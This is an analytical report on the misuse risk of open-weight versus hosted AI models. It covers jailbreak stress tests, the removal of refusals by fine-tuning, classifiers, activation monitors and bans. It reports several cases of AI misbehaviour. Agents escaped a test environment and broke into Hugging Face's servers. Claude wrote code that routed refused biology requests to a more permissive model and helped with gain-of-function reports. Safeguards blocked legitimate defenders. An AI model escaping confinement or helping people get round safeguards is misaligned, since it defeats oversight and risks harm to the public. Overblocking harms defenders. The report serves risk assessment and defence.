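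The results, including the zeros on the cyber ranges, are also out of date as a guide to the open models an attacker can download today. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's hosted GPT-5 scored 27% on one capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Open models improved as well. By December, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had scored higher than GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks, according to Zhang, and K3 is newer still.

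Old weights can become more useful as the software around them improves. This is especially plausible when a model fails because it plans poorly, as gpt-oss often did, though it is hard to know in advance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that how far a model gets through a cyber range doesn't by itself show whether it stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

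### Who can use the weights

A worst-case test estimates what the most capable attacker can get. To find *o*, the assessor also has to ask how many attackers can get it. The four types of attacker that Tse and colleagues distinguish form tiers, according to the changes they can make to a model:

| Tier | What its members can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run a model with existing software and try published jailbreaks, without changing the weights |
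| Skilled developers | Retrain or edit a model on one machine with public tools |
| Professional teams | Retrain the whole model and build software that lets it carry out long tasks |
| Well-resourced actors | Do what the original developer could, with comparable computing power, expertise and private data |

OpenAI's hypothetical attacker falls between the last two tiers: someone who has OpenAI's own training methods but lacks the means to build the model from scratch. Most attackers are far less capable than this.

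The size of a model greatly affects how much hardware an attacker needs to run it. K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes 18 of them. Servers usually contain eight chips, so an attacker would need three servers, or 24 chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, these would cost $72 an hour, or about $1,700 a day. A criminal group that makes tens of thousands of dollars from an attack could easily afford a few days. gpt-oss-120b, also at four bits per parameter, needs only about 60 gigabytes and fits on one chip.

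Retraining can require much more memory than running the model. A common way of adjusting every parameter uses around 16 bytes per parameter, because training has to keep track of recent changes as well as the weights. For K3 that would be about 45 terabytes, or the combined memory of 560 H100s. Other methods train a small number of additional weights and leave the original ones unchanged, so they need little more memory than running the model does. One server with eight H100s is still too small for K3, but servers with newer chips can hold it, so this limit weakens as hardware improves.

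Attackers also need the skill to get several servers to work together, prepare training data and notice when retraining has damaged the model. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of attackers modifying the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Z.AI publishes large open models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the hardware requirements support it, at least for the first few weeks after a release.

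The four tiers describe skill with AI models, not skill at causing harm. A trained virologist might be an ordinary user in this scheme, ranked below a professional AI team that knows no virology. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes instead: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wants developers to specify these before a test, as medical researchers register a trial in advance, so that nobody can choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results. This takes more work than the four tiers, but an assessor needs at least the attacker's subject knowledge to estimate *u*.

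### How the weights reach less capable attackers

Attackers don't need their own hardware if a company will run the model for them. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, people could use it through Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's AWS, Together AI, Fireworks, Cloudflare and many other services, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A fraudster or a novice needs no more skill to use a hosted copy than to use a closed model.

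If an attacker uses an open model through a hosting company, that company could screen requests and close the attacker's account. But the attacker can choose among hosts, including those that screen least, whereas an API-only model is available only from its developer. A host that runs the standard version also leaves the model's refusals in place, so the attacker still has to get past them or find someone offering an altered copy.

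Compression can let a model run on smaller machines. It stores each parameter less precisely or removes parameters that contribute little, usually with some loss of quality. K3 already uses only about four bits per parameter, which leaves less room to compress it than older models stored at 16 bits. Halving its size again would produce a 0.7-terabyte file that would need nine H100s, still far beyond a home computer. Compression therefore widens access to models of gpt-oss's size much more than to K3. It also changes *u* along with *o*, so an assessor should test the compressed model instead of assuming that it has the original's abilities.

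Attackers don't need the skill to disable a model's safeguards if they can download a copy that someone else has modified. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have already published thousands of open text models retrained specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

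The cost of removing safeguards therefore doesn't limit *o* for long. A team might spend a million dollars on retraining, but the next person to use its work pays only to run the model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that of every 100 attackers, 80 are ordinary users, 15 are skilled developers, four belong to professional teams and one is well-resourced. If only the last two groups can use a new model at first, *o* is 0.05. If the model gives those who can use it a chance of success two percentage points higher than the substitute does, open release raises the average chance by 0.1 points. If someone then publishes a copy without refusals and a careless company hosts it, so that 85 of the 100 can use it, the increase becomes 1.7 points.

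Nobody knows how often this happens for the largest models or how quickly. An assessor could look at how soon altered and hosted copies of the developer's previous model appeared and how many people used them. Without such evidence, treating a model's size as lasting protection would be unwise.

### Refusal training

A filter published alongside the weights may prevent accidents or deter casual misuse, but users can leave it out. Protections inside the weights are harder to avoid, and refusal training is by far the most common of these.

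Refusal training doesn't survive further training for long. OpenAI's researchers reduced gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero with one additional stage of training. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to undo refusal training. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident.

Attackers may not need to retrain the model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, for the research organisation FAR.AI. The model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. The researchers then tried three jailbreaks that took an attacker an estimated 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field. The quickest was already public for an earlier DeepSeek model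 and worked without changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

The test measured whether the model gave harmful answers, not whether someone could use them to carry out an attack. But the results leave little reason to count this model's refusals as a barrier, so an assessor estimating *u* should start from what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

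The researchers ran their tests through DeepSeek's own API and never altered the weights, so the result is also evidence that hosting did little to stop these attacks at the time. DeepSeek could still block the public jailbreak on its own service, but copies people have already downloaded will remain vulnerable.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Researchers have tried to use tamper-resistant training to make safeguards harder to remove. In some versions, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so the safeguards survive it. The aim is to make removing the safeguards nearly as expensive as training a new model.

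So far the methods have fallen well short of this. According to Tse and colleagues, attackers can often undo current ones with a few steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment to the weights. A related approach, unlearning, tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. In practice it has tended to hide the knowledge instead, and researchers have recovered it by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Tests that use a narrow set of attacks can also make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

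Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can only make removing them harder. That could still be worthwhile if it stops skilled developers with one machine. But it needs to deter the best-equipped team willing to publish a copy without the safeguards, since everyone else can use that copy.

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In the best-known study, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and others filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data for language models. According to Tse and colleagues, the filtered models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing knowledge far better than models that researchers had tried to make safe after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. The filtering took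 less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

Results elsewhere have been mixed. OpenAI filtered some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model whose biology data hadn't been reduced in this way. After they removed the refusals from both, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict. About half of the data from those datasets remained, so this doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but a developer can't claim much protection just because it did some filtering.

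Scale AI found a more serious weakness in Evo 2, a biology model trained on genetic sequences, whose developers had removed certain viruses from its training data. Researchers restored the missing capability with 50 steps of fine-tuning, which took less than an hour on one H100, and found signs of it inside the model even before retraining. Evo 2 isn't a chatbot, and Scale AI considers its predictions too unreliable for anyone to weaponize it easily. But the experiment shows that a model can partly learn the excluded material from related data that its developers kept.

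Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when it covers a whole area of science. It has done less to prevent general tendencies, such as toxic language, or to remove very specialised topics. Hacking knowledge is especially difficult to filter out because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

Even perfect filtering can't stop a user from giving the model the missing information by adding documents to a request or connecting a search tool. A model that uses new material well may then reason about it almost as if it had learned it in training. Filtering should therefore protect most against novices who don't know which documents they need, and least against experts who already have them. To test filtering properly, an assessor would have to retrain the model, give it relevant documents and see how much of the capability returns.

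In a newer approach, developers try to separate selected capabilities into modules during training, so that they can leave the dangerous ones out of the published weights and keep the full model for their own use. This could suit a company that sells access to a model and also publishes weights, but Tse and colleagues say that researchers have demonstrated it only at small scale.

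## What hosting a model lets its developer prevent

An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights can defeat most of the protections built into them. A developer that keeps the weights can put other protections around the model, and these largely determine *b*, the share of attackers who get past the API. Hosting makes these protections possible, but someone still has to build the filters, investigate the alerts and close the accounts, and a company can sell access to a model without doing much of this. For example, DeepSeek's own API did little to stop the jailbreaks that Struppek and colleagues tried.

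A developer can also apply different safeguards to different customers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 is for general use and has strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations can use it, for defensive security work.

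### From the account to the answer

A criminal who wants a hosted model to write ransomware first needs an account. Some hosts ask for little more than an email address and a payment card, while others check identity documents or refuse customers from certain countries. These checks deter people who don't want to leave a trail and make it harder for banned users to return. They only work if the host can reliably confirm who someone is, and they don't show what that person intends to do. Attackers can also use someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys, the codes that identify paying customers, during their break-ins and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

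Vetted access is stricter. The host investigates each applicant and admits only those with a good reason to use the model. Mythos 5, for example, went to cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Vetting keeps out nearly all attackers, but it also keeps out most of the honest people who could use the model well, and it requires staff. A dishonest employee at an approved organisation could still misuse the model, as could someone who hacks the organisation.

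If a criminal gets an account and asks for ransomware, an input classifier can check the request before the model answers. The classifier is a smaller AI system that estimates whether a request is harmful. To train one, the host must decide what to forbid and collect many examples of forbidden and permitted requests. The classifier can still miss a harmful request in an unfamiliar form. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model. The user may still get some help, but not from the model that worried Anthropic most.

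A request that passes the classifier reaches the model, which may decline it because of its refusal training. This training works best on openly harmful requests. Claude refused nine out of ten of the direct, openly malicious requests from an Iranian user whom Anthropic linked to malware aimed at people inside Iran. The safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small pieces across several sessions. Unlike someone with the weights, an ordinary API customer can't train the refusals away, but may still find a jailbreak.

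The host can also monitor the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Researchers can train a small detector to recognise activation patterns that tend to appear when the model is dealing with, for example, malware. Running the detector takes little extra computation because the model calculates the activations anyway. It may catch a request whose wording got past the input classifier, since the model has to interpret the request to answer it. But the host needs reliable examples to train the detector and has to recheck it whenever the model changes. The detector may also respond to a request's subject rather than its purpose, and flag a lecturer's question about ransomware as if it came from a criminal.

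Finally, an output classifier checks the answer, often while the model is still generating it, and can cut it off. It can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. The classifier has to keep up with the model, and it can do little about an answer that is harmful only when combined with others.

Anthropic calls this use of several imperfect safeguards "defense in depth". How well it works depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same requests. Suppose an attacker has to get past three safeguards and each stops 80% of attempts. If they fail independently, 0.8% of attempts get past all three, but if they all fail on the same attempts, 20% do. A host therefore can't work out how strong the whole system is by testing each safeguard separately.

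### After the model has answered

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. The host can look for it by storing conversations, linking accounts that appear to belong to the same person, and having investigators read what the automated systems flag. Anthropic found a buyer in Moscow who was using Claude to obtain goods for Russian military customers through other countries. The individual requests, such as price enquiries and supplier searches, looked mundane. Monitoring accounts can connect such requests, but usually only after the model has answered many of them. It also depends on the host keeping records, which some customers don't want.

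When investigators find misuse, they can ban the accounts involved, which immediately stops those accounts from getting more help. But the user keeps whatever the model has already produced and may come back under another name. A consultant who apparently worked for Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the system kept working because it ran on the intelligence service's premises with a locally hosted model.

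Hosts can also patch their safeguards. Once a host adds a better classifier, every later request has to pass it, whereas people who have downloaded weights can ignore an update. The host has to find out about the weakness, through its own monitoring or from outside researchers, and fix it without blocking too much ordinary work. The patch can't undo earlier misuse, and it may not stop a slightly different jailbreak.

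As a last resort, the developer can withdraw the model. This reliably ends new use of it if the developer controls every copy and is willing to cut off paying customers. Attackers can still switch to other models.

### When attackers and defenders ask the same question

Most of these controls require the host to recognise a harmful request, which is often difficult in computer security because a company's security team and an attacker may both want to know whether a program has a flaw. Anthropic divides security requests to Fable 5 into four categories. In the table, penetration testing means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

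| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, hiding malware from antivirus software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
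| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, debugging, analysing logs | Allow, accepting some mistaken blocks |

The second category is the hardest. Anthropic says that security professionals do these activities as part of their daily work, and that legitimate use differs from harmful use in who is doing the work and who authorised it. The request may not include either fact, and a criminal can falsely claim to have permission.

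The division between the second and third categories also depends on what other models can do. Anthropic cites Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before then would have been severe, but any scanner can detect it today, so the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing new. This reasoning applies a status quo baseline to single requests. A host following the rule will therefore permit more as rival models improve, even if its own model stays the same.

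Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. It calls this a safety margin and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Because attackers are rare, a wide margin mostly affects legitimate users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a host receives 100,000 security requests a day, 100 of them from attackers. A classifier that blocks 95% of the attackers' requests and 2% of the rest stops 95 harmful requests and 1,998 legitimate ones. If widening the margin raises those rates to 99% and 10%, the classifier stops four more harmful requests and 7,992 more legitimate ones.

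Safeguards on a hosted model can also block legitimate security work. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. An assessor who counts only the attacks that an API prevents will miss this harm to defenders.

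Vetting users can help because it gives the host information that isn't in the request. A host could help a known security company with penetration testing but refuse an anonymous user who sent the same request. Vetting is less useful in biology, where even a researcher at a respected institution may be doing dangerous work, and may not know what it is for. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet Biopreparat programme, where thousands of scientists worked on biological weapons and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

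### Fine-tuning services and resellers

Attackers can use a developer's paid fine-tuning service to weaken a model's refusals without having its weights. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) lists fine-tuning services among the easy ways around closed models' safeguards.

The host can screen customers' training examples, but that isn't enough, because even harmless data can weaken refusals. The host also needs to test the retrained model before the customer can use it, and keep running classifiers on its inputs and outputs. It needs to retest any monitor of the model's internal signals, because fine-tuning may have changed the patterns the monitor relies on. If a host offers fine-tuning without these checks, its API may be much easier to misuse than tests of the standard model suggest.

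Resale can also hide users from the developer. Anthropic sells Fable 5 directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Other companies build products on the API, and their customers may never deal with Anthropic. Someone has to check identities, look for misuse and enforce bans everywhere the model is sold. The developer may see only the reseller's account, with the requests of thousands of people mixed together.

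Some business customers also have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations. A hospital or bank may have good reasons to ask for this. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't review a user's earlier requests.

### Virus research through a hidden platform

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and this project aimed to change how well the virus spreads and evades the immune system. Such work can contribute to vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous. The researchers appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic decided to investigate further, even though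 its classifier had blocked all the related exchanges.

Investigators found that the request would normally have gone through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The scientists worked in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. The platform disguised their location by sending traffic through the United States, and used a service with zero data retention. Its developers got their own access to Claude through unofficial resellers and accounts with invented identities. They had also built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

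Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days. Within weeks, its developers were working from consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. The developers also improved the fallback, adding a test that failed if a forbidden biology request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developers had described as a way to handle excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit reports on the chikungunya research, which by then seemed to have gone beyond a proposal.

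This was one of five biology cases in the September report. In another, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the classifiers restricted the work to Anthropic's weakest models. In a third, a reseller's customer got Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application about how orthopoxviruses evade the immune system. Over 30 days of activity, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts that might be concerning, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The people in the five cases were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm.

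The chikungunya case is good evidence that monitoring can uncover things a single filter can't. The classifier stopped one set of requests, and investigators then found a whole network. If the scientists had used open weights on their own computers, outsiders probably wouldn't have noticed. The discovery may also have been partly luck, because investigators might have had no stored conversations to read if the request had taken its usual route.

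The case is much weaker evidence that monitoring prevents misuse by determined groups. The bans interrupted the platform for only days. When Claude refused a request, the users sent it to a substitute model, as the formula assumes, so the controls reduced their uplift only to the extent that Claude was better than the substitute. Anthropic is the only source for the details, and it withheld names and countries, so outsiders can't check its account. No one can calculate *b* from the case either, because nobody knows how many similar groups Anthropic missed.

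### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order arrived on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect immediately. The Commerce Department issued it as an export control, a rule on who may receive a technology, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* reports. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

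Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. The jailbreak got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The directive didn't explain the security concern in detail.

Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

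In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also launched a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, promised the government more access to important models before release, and began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

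The episode shows that a host can withdraw a model worldwide within hours. If someone had found a universal jailbreak that gave criminals most of Mythos 5's hacking ability, withdrawing the model could have prevented a great deal of harm. No government could withdraw weights that people had already downloaded.

The suspension probably prevented very little harm from the jailbreak that Amazon reported. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the code for the single exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout, so an attacker could have used one of those. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and officials may have feared a broader weakness than the one it tested. But if its tests are right, the suspended model's advantage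 over the substitute, *u − s*, was close to zero for these tasks.

The suspension also harmed defenders, because the organisations using Mythos 5 to protect their systems lost it for at least two weeks. This was partly because Anthropic had no way to tell foreign users from Americans, so it could comply with the order only by cutting off both. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that establish their users' nationality. Such controls would make a future withdrawal more precise, but they would require collecting more personal information from everyone.

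### Are closed models safer by nature?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that open-weight models "potentially present a higher risk than closed models". His reasons were that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He did not call them inherently more dangerous, because he wants testing to settle that. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, went further and said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition".

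Princen's claim is defensible in a narrow sense. If a company keeps selling API access, publishing the weights as well can't reduce the number of attackers who get help, and the company can't tighten its controls on the published copies later. But any increase in that number may be tiny, and the claim leaves out defenders, such as those at Hugging Face, who may need a model that no host can switch off or restrict.

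In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, rejects the argument based on withdrawing access. He points out that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, and says that the people Amodei worries about were never customers. Many companies that publish powerful open models are also largely beyond the US government's reach, and Hugging Face already holds about two million open models, so Krikorian concludes that there is no single kill switch.

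Anthropic's September report contradicts one part of this. Suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware vendors and criminals did use Claude, and some went to considerable trouble to get access and to regain it after a ban. They presumably thought Claude was better, or at least more convenient, than the models they could download.

Krikorian is more convincing when he says that revoking access doesn't affect other companies' models. The virologists' platform had already automated the switch to another company's model. Being able to switch affects the quality of the substitute, *s*, but it doesn't show that a host's controls are useless. A banned attacker loses whatever advantage the hosted model had over the substitute for as long as the ban holds. Krikorian's objection is therefore strongest for models that are no better than existing open ones, and weakest for a model like Mythos 5, which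 Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Eiras and colleagues, who generally favour open release, dispute the common claim that closed models have inherently stronger safeguards. They accept that closed models had typically done better in safety studies, but note that researchers had jailbroken them too, and conclude that closed models aren't clearly safer. This is a good objection to the word "inherently", but their evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, so it can't show how strong any particular API's safeguards are in late 2026.

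The second claim is that a developer can always restrict access to a closed model. Eiras and colleagues reply that outsiders can steal or copy a model, and that some customers receive closed models to run on their own premises. One of Mistral's early customers leaked a 70-billion-parameter model it had received this way. But a model given to customers to run themselves is not API-only. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the strength of the objection depends on how well the developer protects the weights. Eiras and colleagues also acknowledge that being unable to recall or update an open model is a real disadvantage, and that developers of closed models can respond quickly when they discover a problem.

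The third claim is that governments can make closed developers safer through regulation. Eiras and colleagues answer that companies have released closed models with poor safeguards or none, and that criminals can build their own and sell them illegally. The June order showed that a government can act quickly against a company that obeys it. Such an order would have no effect on a criminal service whose operator is able to screen requests, ban users and withdraw the model but doesn't want to.

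## Testing how strong API-side safeguards are

To find *b*, testers have to play the attacker and measure how hard it is to get harmful help from the API. They can't count the attackers who get past its safeguards, because they usually go unnoticed.

The easiest test is to ask directly for something harmful, but this reveals very little about *b*. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which FAR.AI sent four hosted models 360 harmful requests, ten times each, without jailbreaks. Claude Fable 5 gave a harmful answer to none of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Grok 4.5 to 15, so all four were at least 95% safe by this measure. When the testers used jailbreaks, they found hundreds that worked reliably on Grok and Gemini, but none that did on Claude or GPT.

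An earlier comparison, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. GPT-5.2 responded safely 92% of the time on standard safety tests but only 54% of the time under attack. ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 fell from 82% to 31%.

### What to measure

The most direct measure of an API's safeguards is the time or money it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Only attackers able and willing to spend that much will get through, so *b* falls as the required effort rises. How far it falls depends on who the attackers are. Seven hours of skilled work might deter a bored teenager but not an intelligence agency. Only the person who finds the jailbreak has to do that work. If that person posts it online, others can copy it in minutes, which raises *b* sharply.

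Testers should also check how much of its ability the model keeps after a jailbreak, because jailbreaks can make its answers worse. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest grading each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model gives without safeguards. In the formula, a low grade reduces *u*, the uplift from the API version, but doesn't change *b*. Assessors shouldn't count on a large reduction. Timm and colleagues cite research in which the loss of ability disappeared as models became more capable, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability when Struppek and colleagues jailbroke it.

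The tests also have to cover every way of reaching the model, including resellers, consumer apps and fine-tuned copies, because attackers will look for the least protected one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of attackers can get past the safeguards on the developer's own API, but 80% can get past those of a careless reseller. If half of the attackers know about the reseller, *b* is about 0.43, but testing only the main API would give 0.05.

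For attacks that take many requests, *b* also depends on how quickly the host detects and bans the attacker, though bans do almost nothing against an attacker who needs only one answer. If an attack needs 200 useful answers and the host closes each account after 20, the attacker needs ten accounts. A test should measure both how long the host takes to ban a user and how long the user takes to return. The operator of the hidden virology platform that Anthropic shut down was back within days.

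After someone publishes a jailbreak, *b* stays high until the host patches it. Suppose *b* is normally 0.05 but rises to 0.8 while a working jailbreak is public, and that this happens three times a year. Over the year, *b* averages 0.14 if the host takes two weeks to patch each jailbreak, and 0.06 if it takes two days.

To judge a claim about *b*, an assessor needs to know how common wrongful refusals are. They don't change *b*, but a host could stop every attacker by refusing every request. The rate of wrongful refusals should come from the same version of the safeguards, at the same settings, as the jailbreak results. Otherwise a host could test a very strict version and sell a looser one.

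### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI's test mainly measures how hard it is to find a jailbreak. It used 360 requests, split equally among five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half were technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed, and the other half were less technical but more openly harmful.

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, and 500 that an experienced tester had put together. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per field and dropped it from any field where it worked on fewer than four. In each remaining field, the combination had to work on at least half of 24 other requests, and then on at least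 75% of all 72 requests in the field. The researchers called a combination universal if it passed this last test in at least one field.

| Model | Harmful answers without a jailbreak (of 360) | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random tries | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert tries | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
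| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | None found; above about $14,000 if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None found; above about $14,000 if one exists |

The $58 and $278 figures are averages, calculated by dividing what the researchers spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. The researchers also estimated what an attacker would spend to find one in a given field, accounting for the many successful combinations that were near-copies of each other. These estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini in the fields where random search had found any. An attacker who skipped the cheap first screening would pay several times more. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every set of assumptions the researchers tried, so it is more reliable than any of the dollar figures.

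Results also varied by field. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, and the expert combinations found none in Grok 4.5 either. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore wrongly claims that a $58 attack extracted harmful information from Grok in every field tested. An assessor would underrate Grok's safeguards against biological weapons by relying on its overall score, and overrate its safeguards against hacking by relying on its biology score.

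Filters probably explain much of the difference between fields. When the researchers sent their requests without a jailbreak, the services for Grok and Gemini blocked more than 80% of the biology requests before the model began to answer, but none of the hacking requests. Fable 5's service blocked all the requests in every field. GPT-5.6 Sol is a partial exception, because its service blocked few of the requests about chemical weapons or explosives, but the model still withstood the attacks.

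The dollar figures can't be used as *b*. They cover the price of the requests but not the skill needed to build FAR.AI's software, which most attackers don't have. They also leave out the cost of replacing banned accounts, though an attacker who sent as many prompts as the researchers did, several hundred thousand in all, might attract attention. In these respects the figures understate how difficult and expensive an attack would be.

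In other respects the test was too easy for the models. The researchers used only fixed attacks of well-known types, not the more powerful ones that adapt to the model's responses. They tested ordinary chat requests through the developers' own APIs, so the results don't cover resellers or software that lets a model carry out long tasks on its own.

To turn a cost into *b*, an assessor would need to know how much different attackers would spend. If, say, 60% of them would pay $58 and 10% would pay $14,000, *b* might be around 0.6 for the weakest model and below 0.1 for the strongest. Nobody has good data on attackers' budgets, which would stop mattering once someone published a working jailbreak.

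### What "none found" means

When a tester tries *n* random jailbreaks and none works, up to about 3/*n* of all possible jailbreaks of that kind could still work. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a share *p* of the jailbreaks work, the chance that *n* random tries all fail is:

*chance of finding none = (1 − p)ⁿ*

With *n* = 1,000, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the jailbreaks work. But FAR.AI's components can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The test therefore can't rule out 300,000 working jailbreaks for Fable 5, though there may be none.

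The $14,000 figure comes from the same rule. If 0.3% of the combinations worked, an attacker would need about 333 tries on average to find one. The figure is a limit on the average cost, and an attacker could pay less, since the chance of success within the first 100 tries is about one in four. Timm and colleagues give the same limit for Grok and Gemini in biology, where random search found nothing. The limit reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any particular model.

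The calculation assumes that every combination was equally likely to be sampled, which wasn't the case. The researchers divided their 1,000 tries evenly among 23 basic approaches, some of which may allow many more combinations than others. Each approach got only 43 or 44 tries. If all of those failed, up to 6.7% of the combinations using that approach could still work. If one approach accounts for half of the 100 million combinations, more than three million working jailbreaks that use it could have gone undetected.

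The test could also have failed to recognise successful jailbreaks among those it tried. An AI system graded the answers, and when people checked 600 of them, they found that the grader had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology. If the grader missed answers at random, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and usually fall below the 75% threshold. The misses were probably not random, since the researchers found ten universal biology jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3. Still, the zero results in biology deserve less weight than those in hacking, where the grader missed 11%. If the test recognised only half of the universal jailbreaks, the upper limit would double to 0.6%.

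Even a much bigger random sample would not rule out a working jailbreak, and an attacker needs only one. To get the limit down to one in a million, the researchers would need three million failures in a row, and that would still allow for 100 working jailbreaks among 100 million.

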